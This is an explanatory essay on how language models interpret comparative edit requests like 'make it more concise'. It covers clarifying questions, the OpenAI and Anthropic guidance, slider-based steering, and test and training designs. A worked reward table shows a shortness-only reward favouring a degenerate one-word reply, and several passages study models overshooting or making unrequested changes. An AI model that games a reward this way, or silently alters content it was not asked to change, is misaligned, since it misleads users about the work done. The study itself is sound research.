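Even if a model was right to edit the email after the first request, it may need to ask a question when the user repeats that request. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the tenant meant the current draft fell to 46% after she typed "more concise" a second time. The chance of a wrong baseline is then 54%, and the expected loss is 0.54 × 5 = 2.7 minutes, which is more time than the question would take.

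The rule assumes that the answer will prevent the error. Sometimes every plausible answer would lead to the same edit. A 170-word version is shorter than both of the tenant's drafts, for example, so the model doesn't need to know which she had in mind. She may also have no baseline in mind, and make one up because the model asked. If a is the share of errors that the answer would prevent, the condition becomes

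a × p × H > c

If *a* were one half, a question after the tenant's second request would save only 1.35 minutes on average, so it would no longer be worth asking. The agent's question would still save 5 minutes.

Asking a question can also cause problems beyond the current task. OpenAI (2025) warns in its Model Spec that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. For example, an administrator who has clicked "yes" twenty times that morning may not read the question about deleting logs.

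Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them so the user can get them back. The agent could archive the logs in the same way. If an error would then take 5 minutes to correct instead of 50, the agent could go ahead without asking. Archiving wouldn't work if the company wanted a shorter retention period because the law requires it to delete the logs.

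### Comparing all four responses

The rule so far compares a question only with a silent edit. The model can also state its assumption or offer two versions. Suppose a sentence stating the assumption takes 0.2 minutes to read and lets the tenant catch an error early enough that she loses 3 minutes to it instead of 5. Suppose a second version takes 1.5 minutes to read and compare, and neither version suits her in 5% of cases. The table shows how many minutes she can expect to lose with each response, if a question always gets a useful answer.

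| Response | Email, first request | Email, second request | Server logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without comment | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.54 × 5 = 2.7 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Act and state the assumption | 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.2 |
| Offer two versions | 1.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.75 | 1.75 | impossible |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the first request, stating the assumption is the best option. It is slightly better than a silent edit because the extra sentence takes so little effort to read. After the second request, giving two versions is slightly better, but the numbers are made up and the last three in that column are too close to rank reliably. The model could reasonably choose any of those three options, and only another silent edit would clearly be a mistake.

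Stating the assumption won't restore logs the agent has already deleted. The server has only one setting, so the agent can't offer two versions either, but it could describe two possible changes and ask the administrator which one to make.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec states much the same rule in words. A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Before asking, it should look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous, the model should normally attempt the task and say what further information would help.

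None of OpenAI's examples for this advice is a comparative request, but several raise the same choice.

| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless the model knows that the user supports one |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
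| Code to translate, with only code as output | Guess where the code will run and say so in a comment in the code |

OpenAI counts asking "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation in the Rochester example, but in the Giants example the violation is guessing without any context. The difference is presumably in p. Most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean the city in New York, whereas "the giants" could be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. In the card example, the model could easily write a card without asking, but it would be generic. In the last example, a program may be waiting for the code, with nobody there to answer a question.

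OpenAI asks for more caution from a model that acts in the world, such as the agent with the server logs. The model and the user should agree in advance on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model lists its assumptions in a single message, including the dates, non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks the user to confirm them all at once.

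These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI lists no changes to the advice on clarifying questions, but both revisions also included small edits that it doesn't describe. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to a request to make a balanced summary "less biased".

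### What Anthropic tells Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and is also used in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and the document gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for a better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so rewriting its content would be too liberal.

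The second example is close to a comparative request, and it rules out the over-editing that some studies in earlier sections found. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect preferences that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. For the tenant, these would include keeping the first person and the same spelling conventions.

Askell and colleagues say Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They don't define genuine ambiguity in that passage or weigh the drawbacks of asking. This fits their general approach of relying on judgement more than on decision procedures.

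Neither company discusses "make it more concise", but their advice suggests how each would want its models to treat the request.

| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use context, then make a sensible guess | Choose the most plausible interpretation |
| Amount | What a reasonable person would want | More than one deleted word, less than a new email |
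| What to keep | Everything the user didn't ask to change | The content, and preferences she hasn't stated |
| A date that looks wrong | Leave it and mention it | Mention it, and not necessarily correct it |
| When to ask | When a wrong guess would cost more than the question | When the request is genuinely ambiguous |

For the tenant's first request, a model following either approach would shorten the current draft moderately and keep the facts. The approaches could differ when two baselines are equally likely but a mistake would do little harm. A model that followed Anthropic's sentence strictly would ask, since the request is ambiguous, while one that followed OpenAI's advice would be more likely to try one reading and invite a correction. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI also allows a question when a task is too ambiguous and Anthropic expects Claude to use judgement.

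The two companies agree most closely about faults that the user didn't mention. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs while it fixes the one the user asked about. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to add type labels to code that may contain a bug. In a chat, the model should add the labels and mention the suspected bug without fixing it. If the output goes straight to a program, the model should leave the bug alone without comment. Mentioning a problem without fixing it would also work for the tenant's email. The model can tell her that a date looks wrong but leave it unchanged, since she may have better information about it.

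All of this describes how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### How to word the assumption or the question

A stated assumption is useful only if it is specific enough for the tenant to tell whether it's right. "I've made your email more concise, let me know if you'd like any changes" doesn't help, because it applies to any edit. A better note would be "I cut this from 240 words to about 180 and left out the thanks for the window. If you have a length limit, tell me and I'll fit it." This gives the baseline, the amount and the one cut she might regret. It also prompts her to mention the web form's limit.

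The note shouldn't list every change. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The tenant might restore the thanks if she knew they had been cut, but she wouldn't act on a deleted "very". OpenAI also prefers ordinary language to percentages, so "I assumed you meant this draft" is better than "there is a 77% chance you meant this draft".

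Closing offers can become tiresome if a model adds them routinely. In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…". A model could begin a note about the length limit with the same words, but it would be asking for something it needs.

If the model asks, it should ask what result the user wants rather than what the comparison refers to. "Do you want a light trim to about 200 words, or something nearer 120?" is easier to answer than "More concise than what?", and either choice gives the model an approximate length. The options can still influence the user, since someone who had 150 words in mind may pick the nearer one. "Is there a length limit?" avoids that problem, but if the user says no, the model still doesn't know how much to cut.

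On longer tasks, a model can state its assumptions before it finishes. OpenAI introduced this in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that can show a plan at the start so that the user can correct it while the model works. If the plan is right, the user doesn't have to reply. A plan would make little difference for a short email, but it could save an hour on a request to make a large program faster.

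### Setting the amount with a slider

A user can also set the amount directly, so the model doesn't have to guess or ask. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter with up and down buttons, and "add a table" becomes a switch.

One of their 12 participants, who had used an ordinary chat to shorten a text, described the problem that a slider is meant to solve: "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%". For the tenant, that would be the difference between 120 words and 48. The participant then added degree words to try to bring the length back up. This person knew the amount from the start, and could easily have answered a question about it or typed "cut it by half".

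The slider changes how the model chooses each token. The system calculates how likely a token x is when the prompt includes the phrase, such as "be funny", and when it doesn't. The difference is the phrase's influence on that token:

F(x) = log P(x with the phrase) − log P(x without it)

The system then multiplies this influence by the slider's value, λ:

log P(x at setting λ) = log P(x without the phrase) + λ × F(x)

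The slider sets λ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. At λ = 0 the phrase "be funny" has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its normal effect. Suppose the word "glitter" has a 2% chance of coming next without the phrase and a 4% chance with it. The phrase doubles the chance, so λ = 3 doubles it three times, to 16%, before the system rescales all the chances to add up to 100%.

The slider separates direction from distance, as Winn and Muresan's arrows for "lighter" do. But it starts from what the model would write without the phrase, not from the user's existing draft. The model also writes a new text at each setting, so unrelated wording can change. The slider therefore specifies how much to change but not the baseline, and it doesn't prevent over-editing.

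### How closely the text followed the slider

Zhang and colleagues compared their slider method with writing a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". They ran 100 WildChat prompts through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at settings from 1 to 7. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text showed the property, also from 1 to 7. If the text followed the setting perfectly, the rating would rise by 1 for each step. It rose by 0.61 with the slider and by 0.32 with the number in the prompt.

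The results were similar when GPT-5.4 did the rating. The table shows its average increase per step, by the number of properties the researchers controlled at once.

| Properties | Slider method | Number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.31 |

A user who wants a text more formal, warmer and more persuasive at once will get less control over each property than someone who adjusts only one. The slider also worked better for some properties than for others. For anger, the increase per step was 0.81 with the slider and 0.17 with a number in the prompt. For friendliness, the slider's increase was only 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the number, and for generosity it was slightly negative. Perhaps the model already writes in a friendly way, so adding "be friendly" has little effect for the slider to multiply.

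These figures come from a test that covered a much wider range than the slider people used. In the test, λ ran from −10 to 10 in six steps of about 3.3, while the finished slider covers only 0 to 3, less than one of those steps. Zhang and colleagues chose that range because the effect grew strongly up to about 3.3 and then levelled off. That was sensible, but it means the test can't show whether moving the slider one notch makes a difference that a reader would notice. The ratings were also rough, as GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with three of the researchers on a sample of 126 texts.

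The 12 participants did somewhat better with the new system than with an ordinary chat that used the same model. They saw a target text and tried to reproduce it by prompting, then did the same with two more versions. Their results met an average of 3.61 out of 4 criteria with the controls and 3.31 with the chat. They rated their ability to adjust the text at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the chat. But the system also highlighted which words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, so the sliders may not account for all of the improvement. The participants could also see the text they were aiming for, whereas someone who asks for a "warmer" email usually has only a vague idea of the result and has to try several settings to find the right one. One participant tested the maximum first to find out what the slider's range meant.

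Another feature of the system comes closer to a stated assumption. When the user clicks a button, the system suggests up to three preferences they haven't mentioned, such as a tone or a reader, and they can edit or delete these before the model writes anything. People used this feature for 22 of 24 first prompts. They accepted all the suggestions in 17 cases, edited them in four and rejected them all in one. This suggests that people find it easier to correct a model's guesses than to answer a list of questions. It doesn't show that the guesses were right, because someone with no firm preference may accept whatever the system proposes.

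Eight of the 12 participants thought typing was often better for simple, well-defined tasks. The tenant's email is probably one of these, since typing "under 150 words" is quicker and more exact than setting a slider. Even so, participants created 53 sliders for length and only 17 counters, so many people seem to think of length as a matter of degree. A slider is more useful for tone, which has no natural unit, but the tenant would have to choose the property carefully. If she wanted a warmer email, the test results suggest that typing a number would work better, because the warmth rating rose by 0.40 per step with a number in the prompt and by 0.25 with the slider method.

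## How to test a model's reading of comparatives

A single rewrite reveals little about how a model interpreted a request. If the tenant's 240-word email comes back at 140 words, the model may have cut about 40% of her draft, or it may shorten every email to about 140 words. To find out which, a tester has to try the same request on another draft. Detecting other errors requires varying the test in other ways, so a useful test combines several measures.

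### Six measures

The simplest measure is whether the rewrite moves the right way, with m again equal to minus the word count for conciseness:

direction = share of rewrites with m(new) > m(baseline)

Sensitivity to the baseline requires one request and several starting points, such as versions of the email with the same facts in 240, 180 and 130 words. For the longest and shortest drafts,

sensitivity = (m(new₁) − m(new₂)) / (m(start₁) − m(start₂))

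A model scores 0 if it always returns 140 words, 1 if it always removes 40 words, and 0.75 if it always removes a quarter of the words. Only a score near 0 is clearly wrong, because removing a fixed number or a fixed proportion of words is reasonable.

To test the order of degree words, the tester asks for "slightly more concise", "more concise" and "much more concise" versions of the same draft. These make three pairs, and a tie counts as an error:

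order = pairs in the right order / all pairs

A model can make changes in the right direction, and make larger ones for stronger degree words, but still change far too much. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-14B to make colours "a little", "somewhat" or "much" more red. The median steps were about 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 units, on a scale that approximates how different colours look to people. When the request included a degree word, the model moved in the requested direction about 99% of the time. But if a designer wanted a colour 24 units redder, "much" would typically overshoot by about 52 units.

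The test therefore also needs the distance from the range people accept. If that range runs from a to b words,

distance = a − length if the rewrite is too short, length − b if it is too long, and 0 otherwise

To check for unrequested changes, the tester lists what the email should keep. The list for the tenant's email has ten items: three breakdown dates, the plumber's visit, the deadline, two possible times for a visit, the thanks, the greeting and the polite tone. The tester then undoes each change, as described earlier, to see whether it was needless.

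unrequested change = items needlessly lost or altered / items on the list

In code, excess edit distance does a similar job.

The last measure is how closely a text returns to its starting level after "more formal" and then "less formal":

return error = |m(end) − m(start)| / |m(middle) − m(start)|

If asking for a more formal email raises its formality from 3 to 5, and then asking for a less formal one lowers it to 3.5, the error is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The second request should go into a new chat containing only the more formal version, because in the same chat "less formal" could mean something between the two versions.

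*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses such round trips to test document editing and describes their limits. A trivial first edit is easy to reverse, and a poor result doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong. The test excludes requests such as "make this recipe more appealing" because they have many valid results and no single way to reverse them. For comparative requests, checking whether the text returns to its original level is therefore safer than checking whether it returns to its original wording.

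### Scoring two rewrites of the landlord email

Suppose two models produce these lengths, and most people with an email like the tenant's would accept 160 to 210 words. All the numbers are made up.

| Starting text and request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 240 words, "more concise" | 185 | 140 |
| 180 words, "more concise" | 140 | 138 |
| 130 words, "more concise" | 105 | 136 |
| 240 words, "slightly more concise" | 210 | 165 |
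| 240 words, "much more concise" | 188 | 95 |
| The rewrite in the first row, "less concise" | 225 | 230 |

In the first row, Model A also changes "Hi Tom" to "Dear Tom". Model B changes it to "Dear Sir" and leaves out both times for a visit, although 140 words is enough to include them.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Sensitivity to the baseline | 80 / 110 = 0.73 | 4 / 110 = 0.04 |
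| Order of degree words | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance from the accepted range | 0 | 20 words too short |
| Unrequested change | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Return error | 15 / 55 = 0.27 | 10 / 100 = 0.10 |

Model A suits the tenant better, but its responses to "much more concise" and "more concise" barely differ. Model B seems to default to about 140 words unless the request includes a degree word, so it lengthens the shortest draft. Its low return error is less impressive than it looks because only the length comes back. The visit times can't be recovered, since the new chat doesn't contain them.

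A judge who saw only the two rewrites in the first row might give both 8 out of 10, one for keeping the facts and the other for being crisp. Those equal scores would hide every difference in the table, and a developer could not tell from them which fault to fix.

People can also agree about the properties of two texts but disagree about which is better. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges found one answer warmer and the other more direct. Four preferred the more direct answer overall, and three preferred the warmer one. Of the 21 model judges, 15 preferred the warmer one.

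### Measuring the intended effect and the side effects separately

Researchers who study steering methods, which shift a model's output along a chosen property, face the same problem. Some of these methods add an instruction to the prompt, while activation steering changes the numbers inside the model as it writes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced an evaluation suite called SteerScope and used it to test 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024.

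Their suite has 15 metrics. For the intended effect, GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly a text expressed the chosen concept, from 0 to 2. Other metrics covered side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the handling of harmful requests, among other things. For each of these, with higher scores meaning better performance,

side effect = score without steering − score with steering

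Yang and colleagues ran the adjustable methods at several strengths, and side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than the main prompting method without larger side effects overall. The table shows results for three methods on the smaller model, all on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
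|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (activation steering with learned directions) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (activation steering by simple averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A test that measured only the intended effect would rank A-PSR first and miss its much greater loss of relevance. When the prompts were in four other languages instead of English, most methods still expressed the concept about as well, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods.

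Yang and colleagues also calculate a single score from an earlier benchmark, where C is the rating for the concept, I for relevance to the instruction and F for fluency:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Both rewrites of the tenant's 240-word draft are clearly concise, relevant and fluent, so each could get 2 for all three parts. Both would then get the maximum overall score, 3 / (½ + ½ + ½) = 2. The concept rating can't detect overshoot either, because its top level is "clear".

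Another way to combine the results is to subtract the side effects. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) takes how often a judge sees more of the intended value in the steered answer and subtracts how often it sees more of other values. Rates of 80% and 70% give a net effect of only 10 points, but so do 40% and 30%, so it is better to report both rates.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) includes a table of how fast each behaviour changes as steering strengthens another. A similar table for rewriting could show how much warmth or reading difficulty changes with each step in formality.

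### Where the human reference should come from

The accepted range should come from the people who make the requests, because anyone else has to guess what they wanted, and different guesses can lead to different judgments. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), annotators described how they interpreted a search query, then judged texts on that basis. In a few cases, a text was irrelevant under one interpretation and perfectly relevant under another.

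A single correct length would also be misleading. If half of tenants want about 200 words and half want about 120, the average of 160 might suit hardly anyone. A distribution shows both groups and lets the tester score a rewrite by the share of people who would accept it. People also disagree more on some items than on others. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative answers to the same open-ended questions, and for some pairs of answers the raters were almost evenly split.

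Sampling one model many times is a poor substitute for asking people. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as answers from different people, and those from Claude Opus only 10% as much.

A tester could collect the reference in four steps:

1. Recruit people who have a text they want to change, and let them type the request in their own words.
2. Show them versions of different lengths that keep the same facts, in random order, and ask which they would use.
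3. Show them a version with every unrequested change marked, and ask which changes they would undo.
4. Ask what they were comparing the result with.

The tester asks about the baseline last so that the question can't influence the other answers. Since everyone brings a different text, the tester can express accepted lengths as proportions of the original length. A second group could all judge the tenant's email, which would give a distribution of answers for a single text. But they would only be imagining her situation, so their answers would be weaker evidence.

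The tester should also save any earlier conversation and give it to the models. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), sending a model only the last message of a conversation materially changed its answer in an estimated 44.7% of cases.

### How missing context changes the verdict

Suppose the judges learn that the tenant's web form accepts at most 150 words. Model B's 140-word rewrite now fits and Model A's 185-word rewrite doesn't, although neither text has changed.

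Malaviya, Chang and colleagues measured this effect in *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) for questions that lack important details. They took 1,881 questions from five collections used to compare models, and had models write follow-up questions and answers for each. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context could be that the user has high blood pressure. The table shows how often judges preferred GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest.

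| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and answering models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The second row isolates the effect of the context on judges, because the answers are the same as in the first row. The model judges changed their preference, but people's verdicts hardly changed. People favoured GPT-4o only when the answering models had the context too, so the shift in people's preference probably reflects better answers more than better judging.

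Context also raised agreement among judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points, though most of the increases among human judges could be due to chance. Judges cited style or length less often when they had context. However, models generated that context, so the study doesn't show what the people who originally asked the questions wanted.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research agents. It removes details from a complete request, then scores the answers to both versions against the complete one:

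effect of missing details = score with the short request − score with the complete request

For the tenant, the complete request might be "cut this to under 150 words and keep the times for a visit", and the short one "make it more concise". A negative result would show how much she loses by leaving out those details, but not that the model misread the short request, which doesn't mention the limit. Judges should see only what the model saw when they assess its interpretation, and everything when they assess how useful the result is.

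In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explanations of the user's request consistently helped model judges assess safety on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another. A tester who uses model judges to assess responses to "make it safer" should therefore check whether explaining the request affects the judges' accuracy.

### Whether model judges favour longer texts

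Model judges are much cheaper than people, but a judge biased toward long texts would give a model higher scores for cutting too little. Recent studies differ on how common this bias is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better, and measured the bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

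Five judges appear in both studies.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The difference probably comes from the test material. Norman and colleagues used existing answers that varied in quality as well as length, so differences in quality could have hidden a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs isolate the padding, which makes them better suited to testing "more concise". *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that some judges strongly favoured longer answers with the same meaning on tasks with images.

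Four of Soumik's five judges had an even stronger preference for markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. A model that turned the tenant's email into a bulleted list might therefore gain marks for a change she never requested.

### Whether they favour larger changes

A judge may also overlook a harmful change when the rest of the text has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one claim in each of 80 passages, such as by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". In a second version, a model also reworded the surrounding sentences but left the altered sentence intact. The table shows how often judges wrongly decided that each version preserved the original meaning.

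| Judge | Altered claim only | Surrounding text also reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The rewording often introduced more possible changes of meaning. Although this gave the judges more reasons to reject the passage, they approved it more often. The checklist, which told them to look for changes in facts, certainty, frequency and similar details, helped a great deal, but Kaliutau didn't test whether it also makes judges reject good paraphrases.

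Judges may also overvalue visible effort. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, whereas model judges widely rated them better. This is only indirect evidence, because personalising an answer isn't the same as making a larger edit.

Grammar correction provides some evidence against a general preference for larger changes. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), people preferred a fuller rewrite to a smaller correction in 83.3% of cases where they agreed on a verdict, compared with 66.7% for model judges. But the percentages imply only 12 pairs. None of these studies gives judges a comparative request and varies only the size of the change, so they don't show whether judges reward overshoot.

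Model judges can also hide disagreement among people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose stories by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, while a model judge chose them 98.3% of the time. Answers from such a judge can't replace a distribution of human answers.

For the six measures, a program can count words, and a model judge can check the list of items to keep. If the judge compares two rewrites, the tester should show them in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) found that swapping the order of two edited images reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's choices, while repeating the question without swapping them reversed at most 10.5%.

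### What existing benchmarks leave out

Several existing tests cover parts of the problem.

| Test | Direction | Baseline | Order | Accepted range | Unrequested change | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* | partly | partly | no | set target | yes | no |
| Loyola and colleagues | yes | partly | yes | set target | yes | no |
| Tabach | partly | yes | yes | no | no | no |
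| Yang and colleagues | yes | no | partly | no | yes | no |
| *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* | no | no | no | no | partly | yes |

"Set target" means that the researchers chose the correct result. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* does this for 64 texts with 32 goals each. This makes errors easy to calculate but doesn't show whether users would accept the results. The paper also uses many starting points, but it doesn't report how the same request works on shorter and longer versions of one text. Drift measures for repeated requests don't test a return to the starting point either, because they follow requests in only one direction.

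None of the tests in the table compares results with a range collected from the people making the requests. Filling this gap would take the most work, since it requires many people with texts of their own. Adding a test of sensitivity to the baseline would take much less, as a tester could repeat existing requests on several versions of each text and count the words.

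## How to train a better reading

If tests show that a model shortens every email to about 140 words, its developer can try to correct this through training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each request, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Both methods can train the wrong behavior if the examples or the reward leave out part of what makes an answer good.

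### What the training signal has to include

A 150-word email is a sensible answer to "make it more concise" if the draft had 240 words. If the draft had 152 words, it is hardly a change, and if the draft had 130, it goes the wrong way. The wording of the request matters too. From 240 words, 150 is probably too short for "slightly more concise" but may be about right for "much more concise". A reward that depends only on the new text gives all these cases the same score, so for a comparative request it needs three inputs:

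reward = R(starting text, request, new text)

Existing data often mix up the comparative with the plain adjective. CoEdIT, for example, gives "make this formal" and "make this more formal" the same answers. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in GYAFC, a standard collection of informal sentences that people rewrote as formal ones. An older classifier accepted 91.1% of the "formal" sentences, but when GPT-4o applied a strict definition of formality to a sample of 1,000, only 98 passed. The rewriters had mostly removed slang and errors, which made the sentences less informal but not formal. CoEdIT's formality pairs are of the same kind, so many of its "formal" answers may be less formal than they seem.

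For "make it formal", such answers fall short. For "make it more formal", they could be exactly right.

Yu and colleagues built a dataset with three levels of formality by having GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 casual sentences into informal and formal versions, which people checked. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.06 out of 1 at turning informal text into formal text when trained on GYAFC, and 0.88 when trained on the new dataset. Most of that gain came from properly formal answers, since the model still scored 0.83 when trained on direct rewrites with no casual level.

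The researchers used the three levels to teach "formal", but the middle level, casual, could be even more useful for teaching comparatives. A pair that goes from informal to casual is an example of "more formal" that stops short of "formal", and a pair that goes from casual to formal shows the same request with a different baseline.

### Why a reward for the property alone goes too far

Suppose the tenant would be happiest with 180 words. The table scores five possible rewrites of her 240-word email. "Shortness" is the share of words removed. "Closeness" is 1 at 180 words and falls steadily on either side:

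closeness = max(0, 1 − |length − 180| / 180)

The penalty is 0.1 for each of the ten items on the tester's list (such as the dates, the deadline and the greeting) that the rewrite drops or changes.

| Rewrite | Items lost or altered | Shortness | Shortness minus charge | Closeness | Closeness minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 words | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 180 words | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
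| 180 words, "Dear Sir", no visit times | 3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | **1.00** | 0.70 |
| 110 words, no thanks for the window | 1 | 0.54 | **0.44** | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| "Boiler!" | 10 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

A reward for shortness alone gives its highest score to "Boiler!". With a penalty for omitted facts, the best-scoring rewrite keeps most of the facts but has 110 words, 70 fewer than she wanted. A reward for closeness to the length she wanted makes 180 words the best length, but it scores the two 180-word versions equally. Only closeness combined with the penalty gives the highest score to the email she would want to send.

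The size of the charge also matters. At 0.02 per item, "Boiler!" would score 0.80 (shortness minus the charge), ahead of 0.52 for the 110-word version. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in training models to reason in fewer words. Adding a brevity reward to the task reward made the models quickly shorten their answers and get worse at the task, whatever weight brevity had. Multiplying the two rewards prevented this, because a useless answer then gets no reward for being short. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained this way scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens after ordinary reinforcement learning.

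Multiplication wouldn't solve the tenant's problem, though. If the reward were shortness times the share of items kept, "Boiler!" would get 0, but the 110-word version would get 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.49, beating the 180-word version's 0.25. Avoiding overshoot requires a reward that peaks at the amount of change the user wants.

The closeness formula comes from *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train four small open models on 8,732 requests with stated lengths from 10 to 4,000 words. *LARFT* also trained the models to count the words in their own answers. Scores on three tests of length control rose by an average of 20.92 points, while scores on four general tests fell by 1.45. A reward with a peak works when the user gives a number. The tenant gave none, so a developer would have to learn the peak from people with similar drafts and requests. If their wishes vary, the reward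 could be the share of them who would use a rewrite of that length.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues, whose measurements of over-editing in code appeared earlier, also tried to train it away. Their reward for a repair combines success with a charge for excess change:

r = 0.1 − E if the repair passes its tests, and r = −0.2 if it fails

E is again the excess edit distance, so a working repair as small as the known one gets a reward of 0.1. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than one that fails.

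They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each, and compared four methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on the known repairs
- supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs, using the three smallest working ones out of eight attempts
- preference training, which teaches the model to favour its smallest working repair over its largest
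- reinforcement learning with the reward above, using 16 attempts per program

They then tested the models on the same types of bug and on 20 new types, such as swapping "min" and "max".

| Method | Fixed, familiar bug types | Fixed, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
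| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

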